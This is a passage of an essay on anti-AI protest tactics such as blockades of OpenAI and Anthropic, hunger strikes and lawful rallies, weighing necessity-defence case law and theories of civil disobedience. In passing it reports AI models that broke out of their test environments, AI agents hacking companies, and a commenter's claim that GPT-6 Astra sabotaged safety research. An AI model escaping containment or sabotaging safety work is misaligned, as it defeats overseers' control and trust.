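The protesters could reply that the pavement was not an *adequate* alternative, because people had been holding signs outside AI companies for some time and the companies had carried on. The California Court of Appeal rejected a similar argument in the closest precedent, *In re Weller* (1985). David Weller and others had gone onto the property of Lockheed, which made the Trident missile, to hand leaflets to employees. They said they had already tried lawful leafleting and political campaigning, but neither had removed the threat of nuclear war. They also offered testimony from a former Lockheed design leader who believed the missile made war imminent. The court found that none of this justified letting the jury consider necessity. It held that people in a free society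 can never exhaust politics and lawful protest, so these methods remain available even if they have failed so far.

It might help an AI protester that Lockheed was carrying out an elected government's defence policy, while no voter chose OpenAI's plans. But governments can regulate or ban what a private company does, so the court's reasoning still mostly applies. After she was sentenced, Kaufmyn said Stop AI was turning its attention to City Hall because legislators were "the ones that need to stop those companies". That may be good strategy, but a prosecutor could quote it as evidence that she had a lawful alternative.

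Before the trial date in November 2025, Stop AI quoted Kirchner as also claiming a "legal and moral obligation" to stop OpenAI. The anti-nuclear protesters had similarly argued that international law required them to act. The court in *Weller* was willing to assume, for the sake of argument, that it did, but even then the protesters would have had to use the ballot box or the courts.

Judges sometimes let protesters present this kind of evidence to a jury. At the trial of people who had blocked traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge, two defendants testified that they had tried other ways to stop what they saw as an imminent loss of life in Gaza, according to Local News Matters. Like the nuclear protesters, they were trying to change a government's policy.

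#### Could the blockade have prevented the harm?

California does not list this as a separate element, but the first, fourth and fifth elements include it because all three concern preventing the harm. An expert witness can persuade jurors that AI is dangerous without persuading them that a padlock would help prevent the harm.

Stop AI's members often cite Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, who has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 20%. Even if the jury accepted that figure, the defence would still have to show that chaining one company's front door would reduce the risk. OpenAI was closed that day, its competitors were not under blockade, and the police removed the chain. Even a juror who was terrified of AI could conclude that the blockade had not reduced the danger.

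A blockade, like a hunger strike, can work through publicity, and Reichstadter said that the blockades had attracted attention around the world. This may be right as a political argument, but in court it again raises the problem of lawful alternatives, because there are many legal ways to seek publicity. Under *Weller*, necessity is not a defense for illegal acts meant to influence policy while lawful routes remain open.

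From jail, Kaufmyn also spoke of surveillance, lost jobs, suicides and the use of AI in war. Harms that are already happening are easier to prove than extinction, and nobody could call them too distant. But some of them have ordinary remedies, such as lawsuits, and locking an office door would not obviously prevent any of them.

### What the judge allowed

Begert allowed the defence to call Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who has warned about the technology for years. Kaufmyn said the guilty verdict surprised her after his testimony and made her "disappointed in humans". The jurors presumably heard at least some of her reasons for thinking AI was dangerous, since Russell's expertise was not needed to establish who had sat in front of the door.

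Neither the District Attorney's release nor Gazetteer SF mentions whether Begert told the jurors they could acquit her on grounds of necessity. He may have given the instruction, in which case they rejected the defence, or he may have refused it and let Russell testify for some other purpose.

One such purpose comes from the same ruling that went against Hsiung on necessity. The court said he should have been allowed to argue that he honestly, though wrongly, believed that necessity made his trespass lawful. This kind of mistake is no defence to most crimes. But trespassing with intent to interfere with a business requires a particular state of mind, and a person who sincerely believes he is acting legally may not have it. Hsiung had obtained opinions from a law professor and a former prosecutor that his plan was legal. The court reversed two of his three convictions because he had not been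 allowed to make this argument. The trespass offence was section 602(k) of the Penal Code, according to animallaw.info's summary of the case. The jury convicted Kaufmyn under the same section, among other offences.

The ruling would help future blockaders only to a limited extent. It does not apply to simpler offences such as refusing to leave private property, for which the court upheld Hsiung's conviction. An activist who knows that courts keep rejecting the necessity defence will also find it harder to say that he honestly expected it to protect him. The ruling is not settled law either, since both Hsiung and the state's attorney general have asked the California Supreme Court to review it, according to the Daily Journal's *Can you trespass to save a chicken*.

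The judges in *Weller* accepted that people may later see civil disobedience as justified, and mentioned the Boston Tea Party and the Underground Railroad. But they said that people who defy the law must bear the consequences in the meantime. Before her trial, Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that she was willing to accept the consequences and mainly wanted to get the message out.

### 19 November 2026

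On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Ban RSI's friendly, lawful rally and an unlawful sit-in took place at the same building. Mission Local and KQED each reported a crowd of more than 100, while AFP's *'We don't want to die'* (2026) put it at around 100.

A much smaller group blocked the front doors to the lobby. Pho (2026) reported from the scene in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* that at least four people were in handcuffs by 2:30 p.m., when most of the crowd had gone home. KQED reported "around four" arrests, while police lieutenant Mark Moreno told Pho there were four, including Reichstadter's. Officers dragged one protester away while the remaining crowd chanted "Stop AI!"

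Moreno said that police would give the four a ticket and a court date and then release them. Reichstadter was treated more leniently than in December 2025, even though he now had a longer record of arrests. This may be because in December he had broken an order covering OpenAI's premises, while this time he was at Anthropic's building.

At most about one in 25 of the people who came that day were arrested, but Mission Local and KQED both put the arrests in their headlines. Someone who read only the headlines would not know that nearly everyone had obeyed the law. The two groups were not entirely separate. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, spoke at the protest and had also spoken in June at Stop AI's press conference before Kaufmyn's trial. There he urged people to take nonviolent direct action and said that AI companies had "put a gun to all of our heads".

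KQED reported that a protest also took place in New York on the same day. Groups outside the AI safety movement have also used sit-ins against AI companies. In Washington that summer, more than 30 student activists occupied a building that houses an OpenAI lobbying office, and police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry, according to Khan. The students complained about jobs, water use and political influence.

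### What the blockades stopped

The blockade at Anthropic lasted a few hours at most. Police cleared the doorway the same afternoon and then formed a line around the front door. Stop AI's members kept holding signs outside, and the stock market listing went ahead.

OpenAI lost even less on the Saturday in February 2025, when its offices were closed. The defendants readily agreed that they had prevented it from doing business, but this overstated their effect. The weekday blockades of 2024 were more likely to keep people from their desks, but there is no sign that they delayed any of OpenAI's models.

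An AI company is a poor target for a blockade. People who sit in front of a bulldozer can stop the digging while they stay there, but much of an AI company's work can be done from home, and its models train in data centres that may be hundreds of miles from its offices. Blocking the front door delays staff or sends them to another entrance while training continues.

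## The case for hunger strikes and blockades

Before its October 2024 blockade, Stop AI claimed in a press release that a small group could "very easily" stop the development of artificial general intelligence by repeatedly barricading AI companies' offices and data centres. Remmelt (2024), one of the group's organisers, argued more modestly in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* that the blockade would be a nuisance to OpenAI and get the public's attention, but that stopping AI would take many communities working together.

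Defenders of hunger strikes and blockades make four main arguments, which don't depend on one another. They say that these tactics show the public that the protesters' fear is real, and reach worried people inside the AI companies. They also say that the companies have no right to put everyone in danger, and that there is too little time left for slower methods.

### Behaviour as evidence

Most people can't check the technical arguments about superintelligence, so they look at how the people making them behave, and they don't act on a warning if those giving it seem unconcerned. *The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement*, a forum post written from the climate movement's point of view, applies this to effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. It says that they call AI one of the world's most pressing problems but mostly write highly technical posts about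 it, and that "the urgency just isn't showing". *OpenAI defected but we can take honest actions* similarly complains that standing by while OpenAI violates its charter "signals that we don't care".

In *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London*, Trazzi (2025) said on the fourth day of his strike that people's actions didn't match the gravity of what they were talking about. He described the strike as "aligning actions with beliefs".

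Some experimental evidence supports the idea that calm behaviour can hide an emergency. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. When students were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When two other people in the room, secretly working for the experimenters, ignored it, only 10% did. But the experiment doesn't show that one person behaving dramatically can convince a room of calm people, which is what a hunger striker has to do.

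A commenter on *Day 8 hunger strike protest against superintelligent AI* described Shadrach's fast as a "costly signal" of his beliefs. A costly signal is an act that is evidence of sincerity because an insincere person would not make the sacrifice it requires. Suppose a passer-by thinks a campaigner is equally likely to really fear extinction or to be exaggerating. Suppose also that one in 1,000 people with the real fear would go ten days without food, but only one in 100,000 of those who are exaggerating would. After seeing the campaigner fast for ten days, the passer-by should put the odds at 100 to 1 that the fear is real. The figures are invented, but they show that a hunger strike can be good evidence of sincerity even if nearly all sincere people would not go on one.

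A hunger strike is much weaker evidence about AI than about the striker's sincerity. People have sincerely starved themselves for causes that contradict each other. A strike is somewhat stronger evidence when the striker knows the field, as Trazzi did from his time as a safety researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, but onlookers may also conclude that the striker is unwell. One critic in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned* thought Reichstadter's strike looked more like "delusional self-harm" than legitimate protest. The critic also suspected that such strikes serve partly to show loyalty to other radicals. If fasting wins a person admiration from friends, the sacrifice is smaller than it looks, and the strike is weaker evidence of sincerity.

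The defenders' best reply is that a hunger strike only has to get people to look at the evidence and judge it for themselves. In his statement outside DeepMind, Sheremet pointed out that Hassabis had signed the 2023 letter about the risk of extinction from AI. Hassabis's signature is better evidence of danger than anything a student could prove by going hungry, but fewer people would have listened to Sheremet if he had not been on hunger strike.

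### Reaching people inside the companies

Before he began his own hunger strike, Trazzi argued for starting with Anthropic rather than the worst offender, the usual target of protests. He agreed that Anthropic was more concerned about safety than its rivals. He reasoned that because many of its employees care about the danger, a hunger striker at its entrance would start more arguments inside the building than one elsewhere. Amodei had also spoken about the risks more than other chief executives, so he would look inconsistent if he took action against the striker.

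The argument depends on employees having some power and on some of them being undecided. Employees do have some power, because they can press their managers, refuse particular work or resign in public, as Coxon did. A striker makes the question harder for undecided employees to put off, even though he tells them nothing new about AI. He also gives people who have kept their doubts to themselves an excuse to mention them to colleagues.

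Whether sympathy leads to action is much less certain. Trazzi reported conversations with two sympathetic DeepMind employees during the strike, but an employee can easily feel sorry for a hunger striker, agree with most of what he says and still go back to work. The commenter who called Shadrach's fast a costly signal didn't expect it to change any lab's policy by itself. A blockade probably appeals to conscience less effectively than a hunger strike, since it makes life harder for the people whose help the protesters want.

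### No right to impose the risk

Reichstadter's main complaint is about rights. Wilkins quotes him in *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike* as saying that the companies are "consciously endangering my life, my family's life, all of our lives". He also said that, whatever benefits AI might bring, none of the companies has a practical plan for controlling what it is trying to build.

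To justify locking a company's doors, his argument needs three more premises. The first is that a company may not expose people to a serious risk of death unless they, or a government acting for them, have agreed to it. The second is that AI companies are exposing everyone to such a risk. The third is that when no authority stops a company from doing this, the people at risk may obstruct it, provided they don't hurt anyone. Reichstadter clearly accepts the conclusion, because he told Wilkins during his hunger strike that people should lock the companies' doors.

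Everybody imposes some risk on strangers without asking them, for instance by driving, which is the obvious objection to the first premise. But societies limit such risks. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested that an industry should expose a member of the public to a risk of death of no more than about one in 10,000 per year. Amodei's lowest figure for the chance that AI destroys humanity is 10%. If all of that risk fell within the next ten years, it would be about 1% a year, or 100 times the British limit, and it would apply to everyone on Earth at once.

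Amodei's figure covers the whole industry, though, and Anthropic's share of the risk is harder to work out, since its rivals would carry on without it. The activists can answer that every company could say the same, and then nobody would be responsible for a danger they had all created. A factory has no right to poison a river just because four others already do. This is a good answer to the question of blame, but someone who wants to justify blocking one company's door also has to explain how that makes anyone safer.

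The third premise divides people who agree about the danger. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a longtime activist in her seventies, was among those who blocked Anthropic's doorway on 19 November 2026. Focal News' *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026) quotes her as saying that recursive self-improvement was already out of control and that people had to take nonviolent direct action at what she called "a crime scene". Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Palisade Research, also thought it wrong for companies to develop something that they say endangers everyone, but he concluded that governments should forbid it. Developing advanced AI is legal, so Thomas Sorgen can only mean that it ought to be a crime, and the government prohibition Ladish favored is the usual way to make it one.

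Reichstadter would have accepted something short of a halt. He told Wilkins that if Amodei was unwilling to stop, "he owes me an explanation, to my face." An explanation wouldn't have reduced the risk, but the demand makes sense if Reichstadter objected partly to a stranger deciding how much danger he and his children should live with, and never having to justify it to them.

### Too little time

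Reichstadter told Zhou (2025), in *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco*, that nobody could predict when the first artificial general intelligence would arrive or how long a global agreement would take. He said the necessary breakthrough might already be in some engineer's head, and he thought the harm would be inevitable if the technology arrived before the agreement. Trazzi thought it more likely than not that AI would be able to automate its own research and development before 2030, which he considered the really dangerous stage.

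The argument is that an agreement to stop must come before the arrival of a system that nobody can control. Hunger strikers hope to bring the agreement forward, and people who block doors may also hope to delay the system. Ordinary politics is slow, but that doesn't show that either tactic is faster, especially as most of the strikers' larger demands would still require government action or treaties.

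However, governments can agree on treaties quickly once they want them. In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain took less than two weeks to negotiate the Partial Test Ban Treaty, after years of failed talks about ending nuclear tests. If political will is what's missing, protest that creates it could save years. A treaty on AI would probably be harder, because training a model in a data centre is easier to hide than a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, which other countries could detect from far away.

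Some people who defend blockades don't believe that time is so short. Remmelt, for example, thought that "AGI in a year" made no sense. Remmelt's case rested partly on harm that AI was already doing, and partly on an argument that the long-term risk of extinction was above 99%. According to this argument, artificial systems need conditions that would kill people, and the versions that spread best will gradually reshape the world to suit their own needs, whatever controls their designers build in. Small failures would then add up over a long enough period.

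A commenter replied that only a fringe minority believed the 99% figure, even among people worried about AI. The figure also gives little reason to hurry, since at a constant 1% chance of catastrophe each year, the total risk would take about 460 years to reach 99%. Remmelt could answer that the date that matters is when the system is built, because nobody could reverse the decision afterwards, but the question of when that will happen would remain.

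Another commenter thought Stop AI was protesting too soon and suggested that news coverage would be friendlier after AI had done some concrete harm. This advice is sensible if the first disaster is small, but people who fear that humanity might not recover from the first serious failure have good reason to ignore it. By the autumn of 2026, they could at least point to models that had broken out of their test environments.

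### Blockades and the tests for civil disobedience

Philosophers have long argued about when people in a democracy may break the law for a cause. The tests they propose apply more directly to the blockades than to the hunger strikes, because fasting on a public pavement is normally legal.

John Rawls gave the standard account of civil disobedience in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His account covers nearly just democracies, where he thought a minority could use civil disobedience to appeal to the majority's sense of justice. The protesters act in public, use no violence and accept the legal consequences, which shows that they respect the law in general. They protest serious and clear injustices, such as denying a minority the vote, and normally try legal means first.

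An unjustified risk of killing everyone would be more serious than anything Rawls discussed, but it may not meet his requirement that an injustice be clear. He thought disputes about economic inequality usually belonged in ordinary politics, because people must settle many complicated questions of fact and theory before they can tell whether a policy is unjust. Superintelligence is at least as complicated. The activists reply that the companies have conceded the risk. Thomas Sorgen said that the chief executives were "admitting" that their race threatened human extinction, and Reichstadter told The San Francisco Standard much the same about Amodei. This reply is effective against people who think the risk is imaginary, but less effective against Amodei, who admits the risk and thinks his company should carry on.

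The blockades only partly meet Rawls's condition that civil disobedience be a last resort. He thought people could give up on legal appeals once the majority had proved immovable or apathetic, and that in extreme cases they might not have to try them first. Stop AI's press release cited a 2023 poll in which 63% of Americans said that regulators should actively prevent superintelligent AI. This slightly weakens the group's case, since it doesn't need to break the law to persuade a majority that already agrees with it. Remmelt answered that clicking on a poll takes little commitment and that most Americans probably didn't feel strongly yet, which is close to the apathy Rawls had in mind. That justification was weaker by November 2026, because a senator had promised a bill to pause AI and Coxon's resignation had reached a huge audience. Activists who think they have only a few years would say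 that lawful progress could still come too late.

Most of the blockaders have been willing to accept punishment. Kaufmyn served her sentence, and Remmelt wrote that the organisers would go on blocking OpenAI's gate until a court held them in custody before trial. Kirchner, who missed a hearing, is an exception. Pleading necessity doesn't count against the others, because a person can contest a charge and still accept the result. Martin Luther King Jr. fought one of his Birmingham convictions to the Supreme Court, lost and went back to jail. But Remmelt also hoped that winning in court would leave Stop AI legally free to keep blocking OpenAI's entrances. That amounts to asking for permission to obstruct without punishment, and in Rawls's account the willingness to be punished is part of what makes the protest respectable.

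The blockades fit worst with Rawls's idea that civil disobedience is a form of speech. He thought it could warn people but should not threaten them, and that interfering with other people's liberties obscured the message. The protest that led to Kaufmyn's conviction nevertheless fits his view fairly well, because OpenAI's offices were closed that Saturday and the chain on the door served mostly as a message. A blockade that kept staff out for a month would do more to slow AI down but would be much harder to defend on Rawls's terms.

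King had less patience with the majority than Rawls did, and his views suit the AI activists better. In his *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (1963), he wrote that direct action should create enough tension to force a community to confront an issue it had refused to negotiate, and that "wait" had almost always meant "never". He put pressure on private shops as well as the government, so he would not have objected to protests against OpenAI on the grounds that it is a company.

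But King also held that a nonviolent campaign should take direct action only after it had established the facts, negotiated, and prepared its members to suffer without hitting back, in that order. In Birmingham, local merchants had already broken a promise to take down their humiliating racial signs. Reichstadter asked Amodei for a meeting at the start of his hunger strike, so he began negotiating and applying pressure at about the same time. He could fairly say, though, that other people had been talking to the companies for years.

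A larger difference is that the law left the AI protesters more options. Alabama kept most of its black citizens from voting, and King was in jail for marching in a city that would not give his movement a permit. The AI protesters in San Francisco could vote, and the police at OpenAI had offered to let them continue a few feet away. Their best reply is that most of the people at risk have no say in American politics. Shadrach, in Bengaluru, would die in the same catastrophe but can't vote for a California legislator or a member of Congress.

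Candice Delmas defends much more than either of them in *A Duty to Resist* (2018). Philosophers often say people should obey the law out of fairness, or because they have a duty to support just institutions or help others in danger. Delmas argues that the same duties can require people to resist injustice, sometimes by breaking the law. She also thinks resisters may sometimes act secretly, avoid punishment or give up on persuading anyone, even in a fairly decent democracy. On this view, a blockade isn't wrong just because it forces a company to stop work.

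The duty to help people in danger fits the AI case best, but a rescuer needs good reason to think that the danger is real and that acting might help, and must not impose unreasonable burdens on others. Delmas writes mostly about wrongs that are already happening, such as racial oppression, while human extinction from AI is a prediction. Activists who rely on this duty can drop Rawls's demand for polite persuasion, but they have a greater need to show that blocking a door does some good.

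Stop AI's rules are stricter than Delmas's. Remmelt wrote that the group refused to work with anyone who had violent plans. Some members also see nonviolent protest as a way to prevent violence. Valerie Sizemore, one of the group's leaders, says in Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) that it gives people "something other than violence to do".

### Does a hunger strike persuade or coerce?

The critic on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that a hunger strike could either get attention or coerce its target, and that Reichstadter had no chance of coercing Anthropic. The two are easy to confuse because a company may give in for either reason. One test is whether the strike would work just as well for a bad demand. Reichstadter would have persuaded Anthropic's managers if the sight of him starving made them reconsider the risk and decide he was right. But if they gave in because the photographs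 were bad for business, the same pressure could have worked for a bad demand too.

By that standard, Callender's remark that a strike of more than 40 days would be bad press for Anthropic sounds like a mild threat. InternetUA reports almost the opposite, that he doesn't want to go beyond 40 days because he would rather avoid bad publicity for the company. Ferreira's version is more likely to be right because it quotes him directly. In any case, Callender's health limits make it a weak threat.

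Gandhi worried about this distinction. He wrote in 1924 that a person should fast only against someone who loves him, and to reform that person, not to extort rights. In September 1932 he fasted in prison against a British plan to give Dalits, then known as untouchables, their own separate electorates. Their leader, B. R. Ambedkar, had supported the plan. If Gandhi had died, many Indians would have blamed Ambedkar and perhaps attacked Dalits, so within days Ambedkar gave up the separate electorates in return for reserved seats. Ambedkar later called the fast "foul and filthy". Gandhi thought he was appealing to the conscience of Hindus, but Ambedkar had good reason to feel coerced.

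The AI strikers have a particular reason to avoid relying on pressure alone. They accuse a few companies of making a decision for everyone without asking, and a striker who forced a company to change course by threatening to die would be doing something similar on a smaller scale. Other people could also copy the tactic. Someone with a fatal disease might starve himself outside the same building to make Anthropic go faster, hoping AI would find a cure, and a company that gave in to pressure alone would have no way to choose between the two strikers.

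Trazzi and Reichstadter can argue that very little of what they asked for could be called extortion. Trazzi wanted a conditional promise that he thought was reasonable given Hassabis's earlier public statements. Reichstadter would have settled for an explanation, so his hunger strike was at least an attempt to have a reasoned argument.

A bolder defence is that coercion would be acceptable. Nobody has to persuade a drunk driver before taking his keys. If the companies are endangering everyone's lives without permission, the people in danger may be entitled to force them to stop. Blockaders need something like this defence whenever they keep people out of a building against their will, so they depend heavily on the claim that the companies have no right to impose the risk. A hunger striker who only wants to be heard doesn't need this defence.

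## The case for lawful protest and for persuading company staff

Many people in the AI safety movement agree that the companies have no right to risk everyone's lives, but wish that protesters would not go on hunger strike or chain doors shut. Mikhail Samin, who runs the AI Governance and Safety Institute, told the hunger strikers of September 2025 that he deeply respected their courage, but that the strikes would not work, and asked them not to risk their lives.

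### Why a hunger strike may be the wrong tool

Samin thinks hunger strikes can be very powerful when the demand is just, the strategy is wise, the striker has a group of supporters, the public already sees the cause as legitimate, and the target has to give in or look like a villain. He thought the 2025 strikes fell short because a few outsiders were demanding things that no AI company would realistically concede to them.

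His point about legitimacy is a serious problem for the strikers. Anyone can understand why a prisoner would stop eating because guards beat him, but when a man stops eating because of recursive self-improvement, most people learn only that he is very frightened. Samin thought they needed to hear that scientists believe AI might kill everyone, and why. People learn neither from seeing a man refuse food. Strikers can explain the reasons to reporters, as Trazzi did in several interviews, but so can people who aren't on hunger strike.

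Trazzi replied that the criticism applied mostly to Reichstadter and that he himself had not cast Hassabis as a villain. Samin answered that a hunger strike is a bad choice for anyone who doesn't want a villain, because it works by making the public blame whoever refuses the demand. He would have preferred that Trazzi ask DeepMind to call on the government to stop everyone, rather than ask for the conditional promise, because he doubted that the companies would all stop unless the US government told them to.

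The critic on the Effective Altruism Forum who said that a strike could only win attention or coerce doubted that Reichstadter's would even win attention. The critic argued that AI safety was not about to become a major public issue and that Anthropic was not even the most famous company neglecting it, so hardly anyone would notice except people who already agreed. This was too pessimistic. The press did cover the strikes, and a year later the public was paying a great deal of attention to AI risk, though Coxon's resignation and the models that broke out of their test environments probably had much more to do with that. The critic also feared that praise for Reichstadter might encourage people to harm themselves in the same way. This fear was better founded, since other hunger strikes soon followed his.

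A commenter who talked to Trazzi before his strike argued that DeepMind should ignore him if he wasn't willing to die, and should still ignore him if he did die, in which case the world would lose someone who could have done more good alive. This argument considers only the strike's effect on DeepMind and not on any other audience, and the same commenter conceded that the strike had more or less worked as a publicity stunt.

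### Would-be martyrs and their sums

Samin said he would sacrifice his own life for some small chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. But he argues that most people who think they face this choice are mistaken, because they have overestimated what their sacrifice would achieve.

Another participant in the discussion answered that the maths was trivial, since one life counts for very little beside everyone's. With about 8 billion people alive, an act that cut the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average. But a badly judged protest that raised the risk by the same amount, perhaps by making politicians embarrassed to support the cause, would cause 8,000 deaths on average. Whether the act is heroic or disastrous therefore depends on a tiny difference between two guesses, and a person who has already stopped eating will find it hard to make them calmly.

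Samin therefore wanted the movement to presume that people who decide to sacrifice their lives have miscalculated, especially when others who share their values disagree about the consequences. Another commenter wanted a flat rule against such sacrifices, arguing that so many people have martyred themselves uselessly and that someone who is already suicidal might treat AI risk as a reason to die instead of getting help. These arguments are much weaker against a short, medically supervised fast than against a fast to the death. But Trazzi fainted a few days after telling Samin that he thought his own strike was relatively safe.

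A similar argument applies to blockades. One commenter on *Alistair's shortform*, a thread about picketing OpenAI, imagined many people separately considering whether to blockade its offices. Most decide against it, because it might turn OpenAI's engineers against safety work or make the issue more partisan, but the blockade can still go ahead if a few decide in favor. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. When any member of a group can act alone, the person who acts is usually the one with the highest estimate of the action's value, which is likely to be too high.

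If 100 people independently consider a blockade that would do harm, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it would help, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one will make the mistake. Before going ahead, a sensible person who favoured the blockade would want a good explanation for why the others had declined.

Stop AI's members could answer that the other 99 are not independent. People in the AI safety movement read the same forums, apply to the same funders and have friends at the same companies, so they may all be too cautious for the same reasons. If so, following the majority would repeat its mistake. The argument from the unilateralist's curse is a good reason to consult people before acting, especially people outside the movement, but it can't show that the cautious ones are correct.

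### What staying within the law makes possible

PauseAI's rule against lawbreaking suits its goal. Governments would have to negotiate an international pause, put it into law and enforce it, and campaigners who want a new law look more credible when they obey the existing ones. Jeffrey Ladish also thinks governments should forbid the dangerous work. A blockade at OpenAI leaves Anthropic, Google and every Chinese developer free to carry on, whereas a law can cover every company in a country and a treaty can cover several countries.

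A law-abiding group can also recruit people who can't risk an arrest. A foreign student might lose his visa after a conviction, or a nurse her licence, which would be far worse for them than the seven days Kaufmyn had to serve. A thousand people willing to give up a Saturday also matter more to politicians than four willing to go to jail, because politicians count voters.

Extinction Rebellion, the British climate group that became famous for blocking bridges, eventually came to a similar view. At the start of 2023 it announced, in a statement headed *We Quit*, that it would stop using public disruption as its main tactic and put attendance ahead of arrests. The group had years of experience with tactics that led to arrests, so its change of mind deserves some weight, although other climate activists continued to block roads.

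Lawful protest can start slowly and then gain support quickly. PauseAI's British branch held its first demonstration outside Google DeepMind in 2023, and two people came, including Joseph Miller, now its director. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to the campaign within a few days in September 2026, and that it demonstrated at the gates of Downing Street that month. Miller said that "suddenly the message clicks" and gave much of the credit to Coxon.

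This is probably the best evidence for trying to persuade company staff. An employee who resigned and explained why, without breaking the law or going on hunger strike, did more to increase PauseAI's membership in a week than three years of protest had done. Stories about AI agents hacking companies were in the news at the same time, so the increase wasn't all due to Coxon. It is also unclear whether anybody persuaded him. But he could only have had this effect as an insider, and much of the material that the lawful campaigns now use also depends on insiders. Irreplaceable promoted its national walkout with seven quotations, five of them from heads of AI companies or from current or former staff. One was from Leo Gao, an alignment researcher who had spent five years at OpenAI and wrote that AI "might kill everyone and we need to slow down".

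### The protests of October to December 2026

Activists rallied in 50 American cities and on college campuses during the walkout on 20 October, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026), but only about two dozen people stood outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, where much of the industry is based. Their signs included "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers". They wanted Congress to set rules while development was frozen. Irreplaceable had existed only since August, so organising rallies in 50 cities by October was an achievement, even if some were tiny.

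About four times as many people came to the Ban RSI rally outside Anthropic on Thursday 19 November. The turnout was modest for San Francisco, even allowing for the short notice, the weekday and a week of heavy rain. Hunter (2026), in *Photos*, reported that hundreds of people marched in July from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Coxon's posts reached a vast audience between the two protests, but the second was smaller, so online attention doesn't automatically bring people onto the streets.

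In New York on the same morning, demonstrators chanted outside the Nasdaq stock exchange while Amodei and his colleagues were inside for the opening bell. *No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say* (Hendrix, 2026) lists nine groups behind the protest, including Climate Defiance, the New York branch of the Democratic Socialists of America and the AIDS campaigners Act Up. One sign read "Freeze AI", but another read "Stop Tech Oligarchs", and as the headline suggests, the protesters worried that the public would have to rescue investors when the boom ended. People who expect AI companies to fail because AI is a bubble can march with people who fear the companies will succeed in building superintelligence, but the two groups may want quite different laws.

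PauseAI's rally in London two days later was the autumn's largest protest focused on advanced AI itself. Around 1,000 people came to demand a formal moratorium on advanced systems, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). The count is rough and comes from a small trade news site, but even half that number would be far more than the two people who protested in 2023. If the figure is right, attendance has doubled about every four or five months, though two protests are hardly enough to establish a trend.

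On 5 December hundreds more marched through central London behind giant satirical heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Extinction Rebellion organised the march with Pull The Plug, a British campaign group. Pull The Plug's *Let People Control AI* describes the group as a non-violent grassroots movement. The organisers offered pay-what-you-can buses and planned a people's assembly afterwards, where anyone could discuss the results of a citizens' assembly on AI. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* complains of misinformation, surveillance, stolen copyright and environmental damage from data centres, and calls for regulation and democratic oversight. Human extinction was not the organisers' main concern, so although a PauseAI supporter could happily have joined in, the march is only weak evidence of public support for stopping superintelligence.

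The nuclear freeze rally of 1982, which Irreplaceable takes as its model, was about 1,000 times as big as PauseAI's, so advocates of mass lawful protest still have to recruit most of the people they need. The freeze campaigners never got their freeze, although the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to scrap a whole class of missiles.

Much of the work of building it happens online. In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported from an event in Berkeley, California, where experts advised content creators on how to tell people that rogue AI could wipe out humankind. The creators normally made videos about romance novels, climate change or tech tips. Ladish, a former security engineer at Anthropic, joined a panel on how to talk to ordinary people about AI catastrophe. A video can explain why somebody is afraid, which Samin thought a hunger strike couldn't do. A creator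 with a following also starts with an audience that trusts them and doesn't already agree.

### Friends at Anthropic

The lawful protesters disagree among themselves about how to treat Anthropic, and some know its employees personally. Michel Justen interviewed someone named Hu for *Anthropic is running out of friends*, his report on the 19 November rally, and Tadepalli quotes the exchange. "It's conflicting because we actually like these people," Hu said, calling them thoughtful, intelligent and careful. But Hu added that well-meaning people had often done great damage through naivety or motivated reasoning.

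Trazzi argued for choosing Anthropic because of its staff, drawing partly on an example from 2024, when California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill to make AI developers take precautions against catastrophe. He believed the two main pressures on Anthropic over the bill came from Amazon, a big investor, and Anthropic's own safety-conscious employees. He also thought Reichstadter was much more likely to get a meeting with Anthropic's leaders than with OpenAI's, but the meeting never happened.

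Choosing Anthropic because it has the most sympathetic staff has a drawback, since a passer-by might reasonably wonder why the crowd was there. In a comment on Raemon's post about the rally, StanislavKrym argued that politicians and other outsiders would be most alarmed by the recent behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to the comment, Astra had sabotaged safety research, whereas Claude had a reputation for doing such research with enthusiasm.

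### Was the rally too friendly?

Tadepalli tells protesters with friends at Anthropic that the company itself is not their friend. He thought the rally had treated Anthropic as an ally that needed a scolding, when it should have treated it as a company that people needed to stop. His examples include the speaker who took back "shut it down!" and a sign reading "hold swarm help peer ban RSI", which almost no one walking past would probably have understood. He says that no other protest shares inside jokes with its target or appeals to the target's conscience. That is an exaggeration, since civil rights marchers often appealed to their opponents' conscience. But they did it in words that everyone understood, and his main worry is about the public. He asks why anyone else would think the situation is urgent if protesters won't say plainly that something terrible is happening.

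He anticipates the objection that a harsher rally might alienate the employees who care about safety. He also wonders whether the organisers have thought about this longer than he has, and whether the best plan is to be aggressive towards regulators and earnest towards sympathetic staff. He admits he doesn't know the whole situation.

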